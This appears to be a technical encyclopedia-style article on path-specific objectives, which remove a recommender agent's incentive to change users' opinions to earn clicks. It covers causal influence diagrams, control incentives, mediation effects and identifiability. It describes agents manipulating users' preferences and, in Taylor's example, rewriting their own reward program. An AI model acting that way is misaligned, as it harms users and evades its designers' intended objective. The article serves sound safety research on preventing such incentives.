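# Path-specific objectives for preventing agents from manipulating humans

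## Why maximizing user response can reward changing the user

A path-specific objective is a training objective that rewards an artificial agent's action only for its effects along approved causal paths. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed such objectives for agents that could otherwise raise their rewards by manipulating people. The usual example is a recommender system, which picks posts, videos or products for a user. The approved path runs from the posts to the user's clicks without passing through changes in the user's opinions. The proposal grew out of research, much of it at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, that uses causal models to determine what an agent could gain by influencing each part of its environment.

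An agent has no incentive to influence a person if doing so would not raise its score. This does not guarantee that the agent has no influence or that its influence is harmless. It can change people's tastes even when it gains nothing by doing so, and the change can be bad for them.

### Two ways to earn a click

A recommender that receives one point whenever a user clicks on a post can raise its total by learning what the user already likes and showing more of it. It can also raise its total by changing the user. Someone whose interests have narrowed to a few topics, or who has become angry, may click more often and more predictably. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), adding that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes the passage and calls the claim bold and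 surprising. Ward, Everitt and colleagues write in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that it is unclear whether current systems are manipulative. The argument here is about what the scoring rewards, so it does not depend on how deployed feeds behave.

In reinforcement learning terms, the recommender is an agent and the posts it shows are its actions. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes, such as the user's recent clicks. The reward is a number that follows each action, here 1 for a click and 0 for none. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole interaction, and designers often give later rewards less weight. Because users are partly unpredictable, training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average across the ways users might respond. A policy trained to maximize return over many steps can show posts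 that draw few clicks today if they make the user more likely to click next month. Even without a long horizon, as Ward and colleagues point out, a single post can influence the judgment that determines its own reward, because a person reads the post before deciding whether to "like" it.

Leaving the user's preferences out of the reward function does not prevent an agent from increasing its reward by changing them. The standard set-up, which Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) describe in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, already leaves them out. The state of the system records how the user responded to recent recommendations, and the reward function turns this record into a number. The user's preferences instead affect the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action.

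Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate the point with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob clicked because his friends appeared in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records of the two, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The next click therefore depends partly on things outside the record, such as the user's interests, and reading articles can change those interests. An agent can collect more reward by changing them, without altering the reward function.

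Putting preferences into the reward function has a different drawback, because somebody would have to write down which preferences users ought to have. Farquhar and colleagues would rather remove the incentive to manipulate preferences than build an agent that steers people towards the right ones. User preferences are their main example of "delicate state", a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence.

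### Structural causal models

Saying precisely when a change in the user is a means to clicks requires a model of what causes what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses structural causal models, a framework due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such a model has a set of variables, each with a noise term and a function that computes the variable's value from its direct causes and its noise term. The model also has a probability distribution over the noise terms, which are independent of one another. No variable can cause itself, directly or indirectly. The noise terms are the only source of randomness, so their values determine the value of every variable.

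A small model of the recommender has three variables, the posts $A$, the user's opinions $O$ after seeing them, and the clicks $U$:

$$O = f^O(A, \varepsilon^O), \qquad U = f^U(A, O, \varepsilon^U).$$

Invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose the feed is either political or apolitical and that every user starts out calm. A political feed stirs up half of the users, the impressionable ones, and leaves the rest calm. An apolitical feed stirs up nobody. Whether a given user is impressionable is the noise term $\varepsilon^O$; the clicks need no noise of their own here. Out of ten posts, users click on the following numbers:

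| | Calm user | Stirred-up user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical feed | 5 | 3 |
| Political feed | 4 | 8 |

The apolitical feed gets 5 clicks from each user. The political feed gets 8 from each user in the impressionable half and 4 from each of the others, an average of 6. Calm users like the political feed less than the apolitical one, and it gets more clicks on average only because it changes the impressionable half.

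An intervention, written $do(A=a)$, replaces the function for the variable $A$ with the constant $a$ and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This differs from observing that $A=a$. In a platform's logs, readers of political posts may hold strong opinions because the posts strengthened their views or because people with strong opinions sought out such posts, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, makes the same point with a garden example. Turning on the sprinkler today affects how green the grass is tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow does not affect the sprinkler today.

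A variable's potential response is the value it takes under an intervention. $O_a$ stands for the opinions a user would have after feed $a$, with the noise terms held at their actual values. Because the noise is fixed, comparing $O_a$ between two feeds compares the same person in two hypothetical worlds. For an impressionable user, $O_{\text{political}}$ is "stirred up" and $O_{\text{apolitical}}$ is "calm". For the other users, both are "calm".

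Potential responses can also be nested. The nested counterfactual $U_{O_a}$ is the number of clicks the actual feed would get if the user's opinions were those that feed $a$ would have produced. One computes the opinions under $a$, then sets the user's opinions to that value and computes the clicks on the actual feed. For example, an impressionable user who sees the political feed clicks 8 times, but would click on the same posts 4 times with the opinions that the apolitical feed would have produced.

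### The click example as a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram adds an agent that chooses the posts. It is a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops, in which some nodes are the agent's decisions and others are utilities, whose sum the agent maximizes. The remaining nodes describe the environment. An arrow into a decision node represents information the agent has when it chooses. A decision node has no function until a policy supplies one. With that function and those for the other nodes, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model, which supports the same interventions and counterfactuals.

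Decision analysts originally drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a system will do when training optimizes it for a given objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also uses them in this way, to formalize the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

The running example in this literature has four nodes in the version of Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. "Posts to show" is the decision and "clicks" is the utility. "Original opinions" are those the user held beforehand, and "influenced opinions" are those the user holds after seeing the posts. The causal arrows are these:

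- posts to show → clicks
- posts to show → influenced opinions
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- influenced opinions → clicks

The 2021 version has a fifth node, a model of the user's opinions, which the recommender uses to pick posts. With or without this node, two causal paths lead from the posts to the clicks. The first is direct, since some posts appeal more than others to a user with given opinions. The second goes through influenced opinions, where the posts change the user's opinions and therefore what the user clicks.

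### The instrumental control incentive

A variable has an instrumental control incentive when the agent can influence it and thereby change how much it scores. Everitt and colleagues define this with a nested counterfactual. There is such an incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_a} \mid \text{obs}\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \text{obs}\,],$$

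where $a$ is some alternative action and "obs" is what the agent observes before acting. The right-hand side is the score that an optimal policy expects. The left-hand side is the score it would expect if $X$ alone behaved as though the agent had taken action $a$, while the action it really took kept all of its other effects. If the two differ, part of the score depends on what the agent does to $X$.

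In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same idea as splitting the decision into two copies. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. An incentive on $X$ exists if the first copy affects the score.

In the invented example, the optimal policy is to show the political feed, which earns an expected 6 clicks. If every user instead had the opinions that the apolitical feed would have left them with, everyone would be calm and the political feed would earn an expected 4. Because these totals differ, influenced opinions have an instrumental control incentive, and two of the six expected clicks depend on having changed users' opinions.

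The definition requires the inequality to hold for every optimal policy, because if even one did not rely on its effect on $X$, the agent would not need that effect to get the top score. It also excludes side effects, which are changes in $X$ that contribute nothing to the score.

Checking the inequality takes numbers that a designer rarely has, but the diagram alone can show whether such an incentive is possible. By the main theorem on these incentives, a diagram for an agent with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. $X$ may itself be that utility node.

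For one half of the proof, suppose there is no such path. Either the decision cannot affect $X$, so $X_a$ equals $X$ for every action, or $X$ cannot affect the utility, so setting $X$ to any value does not change the utility. In both cases the two sides of the inequality are equal. For the other half, suppose there is a path. We can choose functions so that the decision is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the one before it, and any other utility nodes stay at 0. The optimal action is then 1, which gives a total utility of 1. Setting $X$ to the value it would have had under action 0 makes the utility node on the path 0. The total utility falls from 1 to 0, so the incentive exists in this model.

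In the click example, the posts are the decision itself, so the test applies only to the other nodes. No path leads from the posts to the user's original opinions, because nothing the recommender shows today can change what the user believed beforehand. The recommender would benefit from choosing those opinions, which decision theorists would call positive value of control, but it has no means of choosing them. The same is true of the model of the user's opinions, the fifth node in the 2021 version, which is fixed before the posts are chosen. Clicks lie at the end of a path, so they admit an incentive. This incentive is intended, because without it the recommender would have no reason to find posts that people enjoy. The concern is influenced opinions, which lie on the path from posts to clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest how a recommender might exploit this node: if emotional users are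 easier to predict, posts that provoke strong emotions will raise the click rate.

The same test can compare whole training methods. *MONA* (2025) applies it to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and to a redesigned one that does not optimize over later steps. The ordinary agent has a control incentive over the current and all later states and rewards, while the redesigned agent has one only over the current state and reward.

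### From a possible incentive to an actual one

In the theorem, "admits" means only that if the graph contains a path, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the graph, which shows only which variables directly affect which others, from the model, which also specifies how strongly and in what way the variables depend on one another. Many models share one graph, so a path doesn't establish that the system a designer is worried about has the incentive. If there is no path, no model with that graph has it.

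An agent can influence users without having an incentive to do so, as a change to the invented numbers shows. Suppose the political feed gets 6 clicks from every user, calm or stirred up, and the apolitical feed still gets 5 from calm ones. The diagram keeps the same arrows, and the political feed is still optimal. Resetting opinions to what the apolitical feed would have produced now leaves the score at 6, so the agent no longer has an incentive to influence users. But the political feed still stirs up half of them.

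An incentive that exists may also never affect a trained system's behavior, because the definition refers to optimal policies and training may not reach one. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore distinguish two notions. User tampering is "learnable" when influencing the user's preferences would increase the agent's reward. An algorithm "exploits" it only when its learned policy recommends something, in at least one state, that the same training would not have led it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Learnability is necessary for exploitation but not sufficient. Finding out what a particular recommender does therefore means testing for exploitation, which requires a comparison with a world that can only be simulated.

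The graph also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. A path worth one click in a million looks the same as a path worth half the revenue. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that the analysis is only as good as the analyst's knowledge of the causal relationships. Their theorem also covers only a single decision, while a feed makes thousands. An analyst can treat the whole policy as one large decision, or analyze one decision at a time while holding the policies for all the others fixed. According to Everitt, Fox and colleagues, the first option makes it unclear which decision an incentive belongs to, and the second assumes that later policies would not adapt.

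Finding no path through influenced opinions is thus more useful to a designer than finding one. A path doesn't determine how much a recommender gains from changing its users, but without one the gain is zero whatever the numbers are, and the designer can establish this before training.

### Changing the score

On the path from posts to clicks, posts affect people's opinions, and those opinions affect what they click. Cutting the first link would require showing people only posts that cannot affect what they think, which is hardly possible for a news feed. If the second link were cut, clicks would be independent of opinions, so they would no longer carry information about what people like. Both links are facts about people, but the designer does control which quantity the agent is trained to maximize, and it need not be actual clicks.

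Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The model must predict whether the original user would click, without absorbing the effects of posts the user has read since. Training it on posts offered individually might achieve this. Carey defines the substitute score counterfactually, as the clicks the user would give after seeing inert posts that leave preferences unchanged. In both designs, the actual posts still affect the user's actual opinions, but those opinions no longer lie on a path to the score, so by the theorem the recommender has no incentive to influence them. The recommender does have an incentive to influence the substitute clicks, so it still has reason to look for posts that suit the user.

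In the original version of the invented example, the apolitical feed can serve as the inert posts. Each feed's score is then the number of clicks it would get from users whose opinions are those the apolitical feed produces, who are calm. The apolitical feed scores 5 and the political feed 4, so the agent switches to the apolitical one. The platform loses one actual click in every ten posts, since the political feed had been ahead by that much.

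Nobody can observe these hypothetical clicks, because real users click according to the opinions they actually have. Someone must estimate the clicks and decide which posts count as inert. Farquhar and colleagues generalize the construction beyond clicks and opinions by having the agent maximize the part of its action's effect on the return that does not pass through the delicate state.

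## Measuring the effect of an action along chosen causal paths

Rewarding an action for only part of its effect requires a way to divide the effect into parts. Medical statisticians faced this problem long before recommender systems existed. In one classic example, a birth-control pill may directly raise the risk of thrombosis but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. A trial that compares women who take the pill with women who do not measures the combined effect. To learn what the drug itself does, a researcher needs to isolate the part of the effect that does not go through pregnancy.

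Path-specific objectives rely on definitions from Judea Pearl's 2001 conference paper *Direct and Indirect Effects*, later posted online (Pearl, 2013). The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland had developed essentially the same notion of a direct effect in 1992.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

These effects compare a new action $a$ with a reference action $\bar a$, such as showing a post and not showing it. With $O$ for the user's opinions and $U$ for clicks, as before:

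$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= \mathbb{E}[U_a - U_{\bar a}]\\
\text{natural direct effect} &= \mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,O_{\bar a}} - U_{\bar a}]\\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= \mathbb{E}[U_{\bar a,\,O_a} - U_{\bar a}]
\end{aligned}$$

An ordinary randomized experiment measures the total effect. The natural direct effect is the change in clicks from showing the post to users who keep the opinions they would have had without it. The natural indirect effect is the change from giving users the opinions the post would have produced, without showing them the post.

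"Natural" means that each user keeps the value of $O$ they would otherwise have had. A controlled direct effect is measured with $O$ set to the same value for everyone, and the two effects can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works for that patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero because the patient would have taken no aspirin without treatment, but its controlled direct effect at a positive dose of aspirin is not zero.

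Here is an example with invented numbers. Let $x$ be 1 if a user sees a post and 0 otherwise. The post fully determines one of the user's opinions, so $z = x$, and the probability of a click is $0.3 + 0.2x + 0.1z + 0.3xz$. This gives four click probabilities:

| | Opinion without the post ($z=0$) | Opinion with the post ($z=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| No post ($x=0$) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Post ($x=1$) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

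Showing the post moves a user from the top left cell to the bottom right, a total effect of 0.6. The direct effect is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the indirect effect is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

The direct and indirect effects add up to only half of the total effect. The missing 0.3 comes from the term $0.3xz$, the extra appeal that the post has for someone who holds the opinion it promotes. Each effect is measured by changing only one input, so neither includes this term. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In the example, restoring the old opinion while the user still sees the post lowers the click probability from 0.9 to 0.5, and 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6. In a linear model, which has no product terms, a change and its reverse have equal and opposite effects, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

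An analyst can also make the direct and indirect effects add up to the total by assigning the interaction to one of them. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) describes both versions. In this example, the split would be either 0.2 direct plus 0.4 indirect or 0.5 direct plus 0.1 indirect. For removing an incentive to change opinions, 0.2 is the direct effect to use, because the 0.5 includes clicks that happen only because the post changed the user's mind.

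Interactions can even give the total effect the opposite sign from both the direct and indirect effects. In the earlier example, choosing the political feed over the apolitical one had a total effect of one extra click in ten posts. The direct effect is −1, since calm users click 4 times on the political feed instead of 5 times on the apolitical one. The indirect effect is also −1, because the apolitical feed would get an average of 4 clicks instead of 5 if users had the opinions that the political feed produces. The interaction between the posts and the opinions they produce adds 3 clicks, which brings the total to +1.

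### Effects along chosen paths

Most systems have more than one variable between the action and the outcome. Suppose that posts also affect how often a user visits the platform, that visits bring clicks, and that frequent visitors see more of the feed and change their opinions more. The graph then has these arrows:

- posts → visits, opinions and clicks
- visits → opinions and clicks
- opinions → clicks

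A designer might let posts earn clicks by bringing people back, but not by changing what people think. The approved paths are then posts → clicks and posts → visits → clicks.

Pearl's path-specific effect covers any such choice. The analyst selects a set of arrows $g$ that contains the approved paths, and then, with the noise terms held fixed:

1. runs the model under the reference action and records the value of every variable;
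2. runs it again under the new action, passing each variable the new value of a cause if the arrow between them is in $g$ and the recorded value if it is not;
3. subtracts the outcome of the first run from the outcome of the second.

In the second run, the function for a variable $X_i$ becomes $f_i(P_i, \bar P_i, \varepsilon_i)$, where $P_i$ are its causes along arrows in $g$ and $\bar P_i$ are its other causes at their recorded values. In the visits example, neither arrow into opinions is in $g$, so opinions stay as they were under the reference action. Clicks depend on the new posts, the visits those posts produce and the old opinions. Averaging over the noise gives the expected effect. The natural direct effect is the case where $g$ contains only the arrow from posts to clicks, and the natural indirect effect is the case where $g$ contains every arrow except that one.

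Cutting an arrow into a variable is different from freezing the variable. Pearl points out that eliminating the headaches a drug causes is not the same as setting headaches to zero, because people also get headaches for other reasons. Likewise, if the analyst cuts the arrows from the feed to a user's opinions, those opinions still vary with the news and with friends' views.

One of Pearl's main examples was discrimination in hiring. A US court had ruled that the central question was whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same. Pearl reads this as a natural direct effect of sex on hiring, with qualifications held at the values they would have had without the change of sex. Machine learning researchers first used path-specific effects for this kind of problem. In 2018, Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser proposed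 training predictors under a limit on the effect of a sensitive attribute along unfair paths. In 2019, Silvia Chiappa proposed correcting individual decisions to what they would have been had the attribute differed along those paths only. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) includes a version of path-specific effects that conditions on what an analyst has observed about a person. In all of these, the cause is an attribute of the person being judged. A 2018 medical study by Nabi, Phyllis Kanki and Shpitser is closer to an agent's choice of action, because it optimized a treatment policy for a path-specific effect. As Farquhar and colleagues note, it covered only a single time step.

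### What experiments can and cannot reveal

Every path-specific effect has a value in a fully specified model, but the available data may not be enough to determine it. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every model that has the same graph and implies the same distribution of the available data. If its value can differ between such models, collecting more data of the same kind will not help.

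To see what a user's opinions would have been without certain posts, a platform has to withhold the posts from that user, so it cannot also observe the same user's opinions after seeing them. Robins and Greenland noted that the exception would be a crossover trial without carryover, in which each person goes through both conditions and returns to the starting state in between. That may work for a drug that washes out of the body, but not for posts that change a user's opinions, because the change carries over into the next condition.

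Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, show how much this can hide with a pair of very small models. Recast in terms of a post and an opinion, each has three equally common types of user. The table gives whether a user holds the opinion without the post and then with it:

| User type | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no → yes | yes → yes |
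| 2 | yes → no | yes → no |
| 3 | yes → no | no → no |

In both models, two thirds of users hold the opinion without the post and one third hold it with the post, so no experiment can distinguish the models. But the post changes every user's mind in the first model and only a third of users' minds in the second. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) proves more generally that two populations can produce identical data while differing in how each person's outcome with a treatment relates to their outcome without it.

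Some path-specific effects do not depend on that relation. If posts, opinions and clicks are the only variables and their noise terms are independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,O_{\bar a}}] = \sum_o \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, o]\; P(o \mid \bar a).$$

One group of users, who get the reference posts, shows how common each opinion $o$ would have been. A second group, which gets the new posts and doesn't need to include anyone from the first, shows how often people with each opinion click on those posts.

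The formula needs some users who saw the new posts but hold the opinions that the reference posts would have produced. In the invented example there are none, because everyone who sees the post adopts its opinion. The platform's logs would contain only the click rates 0.3 and 0.9, and no analysis of them could recover the 0.5 needed to calculate the direct effect. An experimenter would have to set users' opinions separately from the posts they see. Avin and colleagues assume that the analyst has the results of every intervention of this kind, which is a strong assumption when the variable is a person's opinion.

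### The recanting witness

Even with all those experiments, some choices of paths are out of reach. Avin and colleagues give a test that requires only the graph. A node $R$, other than the action, is a recanting witness if

- a directed path in $g$ leads from the action to $R$,
- a directed path in $g$ leads from $R$ to the outcome, and
- another directed path leads from $R$ to the outcome in the full graph but not in $g$.

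Experiments cannot identify the path-specific effect if such a node exists, but they can if there is none and the noise terms are independent. The name compares $R$ to a witness who changes their story, because $R$ behaves along one path as if the agent had taken the new action and along another as if the agent had taken the reference action.

Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which leads to antibiotics, and severe headaches, which lead to painkillers. Everything except the headaches affects survival directly.

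Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it. This excludes the arrow from painkillers to survival. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so no approved path leads onward from headaches, and the graph has no recanting witness. The calculation uses headaches as they would be without AZT and everything else as it would be with AZT:

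$$\sum_h P(\text{survival} \mid do(\text{AZT}, h))\; P(h \mid do(\text{no AZT})).$$

Two separate experiments supply the two factors.

Now suppose the researcher asks the same question about antibiotics, excluding the arrow from antibiotics to survival. Pneumonia is a recanting witness here because it harms patients directly, along an approved path, and also affects survival through antibiotics, along an excluded one. To calculate the effect, the researcher needs to know whether the same patient would get pneumonia with AZT, which determines the direct harm, and whether they would get it without AZT, which determines the antibiotics they would receive. The two small models disagree on joint facts of this kind.

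The recommender with visits fails for the same reason. Visits lead to clicks directly, which the designer approves, and also by changing opinions, which the designer excludes. Scoring a post would require knowing how often the same user would visit with the post and how often without it.

Farquhar and colleagues' general model of an agent acting over several steps also has this structure, and they conclude that experiments can identify path-specific effects only over a single step. The conclusion is correct, but they misstate the test by writing that an effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness. Under the original theorem, it is unidentifiable when there is one. Their example, the non-delicate part of the state one step after the action, is a recanting witness, so it can explain the failure to identify effects over several steps only if the original wording is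 used.

A designer can get rid of a recanting witness by excluding both of its paths. If posts earned no credit for visits, visits would stay at their reference level throughout. This would remove the problem, but it would also remove any reward for bringing people back. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) likewise studies a path that does not run through such a variable, and gives four ways to identify the effect when other common causes are unmeasured. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) deals with the case in which the recanting witness itself is unmeasured.

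Linear models are an exception to the theorem. In these models, the action shifts the witness by the same amount for everyone with the same background, so the witness's value under one action determines its value under the other.

Shpitser extended the theory in 2013 to longitudinal settings, with repeated actions and hidden variables. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser explain in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) that the extension groups variables that share hidden causes into "districts". An effect cannot be identified if the new action enters a district along one arrow and the reference action enters it along another. For example, a user's unrecorded mood might affect both opinions and clicks. Opinions and clicks would then form one district, and the natural direct effect of a post would be unidentifiable even over a single step. The procedure is complete, meaning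 that if it finds no formula for an effect, none exists without further assumptions. It can therefore establish which effects of a feed that acts thousands of times can be determined from the data.

### Assumptions that connect two worlds

The formula for the simple graph assumes that the noise terms are independent. This makes $U_{a,o}$, the clicks a user would give if they saw the post and held opinion $o$, statistically independent of $O_{\bar a}$, the opinion they would hold if they did not see the post. This is a cross-world independence assumption, because the two quantities belong to situations that cannot both occur.

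The main objection to the cross-world independence assumption is that nobody can test it. If experimenters could randomize both posts and opinions, they could detect an ordinary hidden common cause by comparing users who were assigned an opinion with users who formed it themselves. But they could not detect a factor that affects opinions only when the post is absent and clicks only when it is present, because that factor would never affect both in the same world.

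*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) constructs such a case for knee replacement surgery, which may improve quality of life partly by letting people walk faster. In the example, a hypothetical gene damages the knee joint and also makes surgical wounds scar. Without surgery, the gene slows walking. With surgery, the artificial joint removes the gene's effect on walking, but the scars lower quality of life. The gene therefore links walking speed without surgery to quality of life with surgery, and the formula gives the wrong answer even though there is no ordinary confounding.

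Some defenders of the assumption doubted that any realistic process could behave like this. Robins and colleagues answer with two hypothetical studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. In the trial, researchers assign the drug at random and a clinic treats its side effects. Outside the trial, people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. A person's willingness to accept medical care affects whether they take the drug outside the trial and whether they use the clinic inside it. An analyst with data only on trial membership, drug use and eyesight would find no sign of the problem.

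Pearl holds that such independence assumptions are meaningful only as consequences of a model of the mechanisms. An analyst who can defend the claim that no omitted factor enters two mechanisms can also defend cross-world independence. On this view, the gene or the willingness to accept care is a factor missing from the graph. This reply does not answer the critics' point, since no trial on the recorded variables would have alerted the analyst to the omission. However, Robins and colleagues accept that a trial that finds no ordinary confounding should almost certainly raise a Bayesian's confidence in cross-world independence. Andrews and Didelez stress that the assumption is sufficient but not necessary for identification, so other assumptions can take its place.

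Nabi and Benkeser work out one alternative, which uses a marker, fixed before treatment, that determines what the intermediate variable would be without treatment. In a vaccine trial, the marker would identify the people who would catch the infection if unvaccinated. Setting each person's infection status to the value of the marker then gives the nested counterfactual within a single world. If researchers can measure the marker, they can test some of the method's assumptions. These assumptions are strong. They imply, for instance, that the vaccine never causes an infection, and Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that they hold in most settings. For a recommender, the marker would have to be a trait that determines in advance what a user would come to think without the feed.

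### Bounds, simulators and random draws

An analyst who rejects cross-world assumptions can still calculate a range. If clicks and opinions each take two values, the probability of a click with the new post and the reference opinion satisfies

$$\sum_o \max\{0,\, P(o\mid\bar a) + P(U{=}1\mid a,o) - 1\} \;\le\; P(U_{a,O_{\bar a}}{=}1) \;\le\; \sum_o \min\{P(o\mid\bar a),\, P(U{=}1\mid a,o)\}.$$

Subtracting the click rate under the reference action gives bounds on the direct effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of users would hold an opinion without the post. Users who see the post click with probability 0.8 if they hold the opinion and 0.4 if they do not, and the click rate without the post is 0.4. Under cross-world independence, the direct effect is 0.2. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5, so we cannot tell from the data whether the post directly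 increases or decreases clicks. The bounds differ because we do not know which users would have held the opinion without the post. They would coincide if all users would have held it or none would have.

Robins and colleagues call these bounds sharp, meaning that no narrower range follows from the same data. Nabi and Benkeser cite later work showing that they are not always sharp. Further assumptions can narrow a range. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) gives the example of monotonicity, the assumption that a cause never pushes different people in opposite directions. Assuming that the post never leads anyone to adopt the opinion would rule out the first of the two small models, in which it leads one user in three to do so. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) also treats two intermediate variables in sequence, which is closer to the structure of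 a feed.

Recanting witnesses cause no difficulty in a simulator with known noise. The designer draws the random numbers for one simulated user, runs the simulation under both actions with the same numbers, and records the value of every variable under each action. Farquhar and colleagues' method relies on this approach.

However, the answer is only as accurate as the simulator's model of individuals, and a simulator can match the data without modelling individuals correctly. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) describes the same problem in simulated robot tasks, where two models can match on every visible trajectory but attribute it to different hidden disturbances, and so give different predictions of what another action would have done. A platform could fit either of the two small models to its logs, and each would predict every experiment perfectly. *Counterfactual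 World Models* (2026) lists a known simulator as one way to supply the missing link between outcomes under different actions. Such simulators exist for physical systems, but using a simulator of users that a platform has fitted to its own logs means making an additional assumption about people.

Other researchers estimate a different quantity. They replace the opinion that this user would have held under the reference action with one drawn at random from the opinions that users would hold under that action. Experiments can identify the resulting "interventional" effects without cross-world assumptions, and *Detecting and Understanding the Difference between Natural Mediation Effects* (2024) notes that they equal the natural effects whenever cross-world independence holds. A related method replaces a recanting witness with a random "twin" along one of its paths.

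Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, tested how closely the twin version matches the original. The twin version is zero when a path carries no effect for anyone, and it has the right sign when the path pushes everyone in the same direction. They then simulated 320 settings in four scenarios where that second condition fails. Depending on the scenario, the two versions disagreed about the sign of an effect in 5% to 43% of cases and about which path mattered more in 15% to 56%. The disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between a person's two potential values of the witness, which cannot be learned from any data. An agent trained on the twin version could therefore be rewarded for posts whose true effect along the approved paths is negative.

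The agent would still have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues observe that even an inaccurate estimate of the delicate state removes the incentive, provided the estimate does not depend on the agent's action. A bad estimate makes the agent worse at finding posts that suit people, because the agent scores the posts against opinions those people would not have had.

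### Splitting the action

In 2010, Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed dividing the action instead of using two worlds. In their smoking example, they assume that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. The direct effect of smoking is then the difference in heart attacks between non-smokers and people who smoke but have the blood pressure of non-smokers. Under these assumptions, people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes would have the blood pressure of non-smokers. A trial could assign nicotine and the other toxins separately, in four groups, and measure the effect in the ordinary way.

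Effects of this kind are called separable. Before nicotine-free cigarettes exist, researchers have data only on people exposed to both parts or neither, but under suitable conditions they can predict the results of the four-group trial. The practical advantage is that a later trial can prove the prediction wrong. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) confirms that, for survival data, separable effects have the same formula as natural effects but require different assumptions. Its example divides chemotherapy into a part that causes toxicity and a part that kills cancer cells.

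Here, a recanting witness is a variable that both parts of the action affect. When one exists, existing data cannot predict the parts' separate effects. A four-group trial could still measure them, but they would no longer correspond to any path-specific effect of the original action. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) objects that, when such variables are present, separable effects do not measure how much of an effect an intermediate variable transmits. The method also depends on finding a believable division of the action. Nabi and Benkeser consider such a division reasonable for vaccines, where the ingredients that produce immunity differ from those that produce side effects, but more contentious elsewhere.

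*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) makes the question of what a trial could measure more precise by using a test from Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025). The test determines whether physical operations can produce samples of a given counterfactual, for instance by sending one value of a cause to one of its effects and a different value to another. A platform might attempt this by pairing one article's headline with another's text, since the headline attracts the click and readers are persuaded mostly by the text. The experiment would isolate the direct effect only if headlines alone did not change anyone's mind.

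## How a path-specific objective is defined and optimized

A designer who can compute the direct effect of every available action can train an agent to maximize that effect instead of the total effect. Jessica Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) formalized an early objective of this kind, based on an idea from the researcher Chris Olah. In one of Taylor's examples, an agent's reward comes from a program that the agent could rewrite. If the agent maximizes reward but ignores every effect that goes through the program's source code, it has no reason to rewrite the program.

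### Ignoring one channel

Let $A$ be the agent's action, $B$ the channel it should ignore, and $C$ the outcome, which has utility $U(C)$. Taylor's agent may choose at random, so a solution is a distribution over actions. The score of a candidate distribution $d'$ depends on the agent's current distribution $d$:

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\;\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\;\; A' \sim d',\;\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

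The action $A$, drawn from the current distribution, affects only the channel. A second action $A'$, drawn from the candidate distribution, affects everything else. A distribution $d$ is optimal if no candidate scores higher than $d$ when the action affecting the channel is drawn from $d$. As with a Nash equilibrium, at least one optimal distribution always exists, but it may require the agent to randomize.

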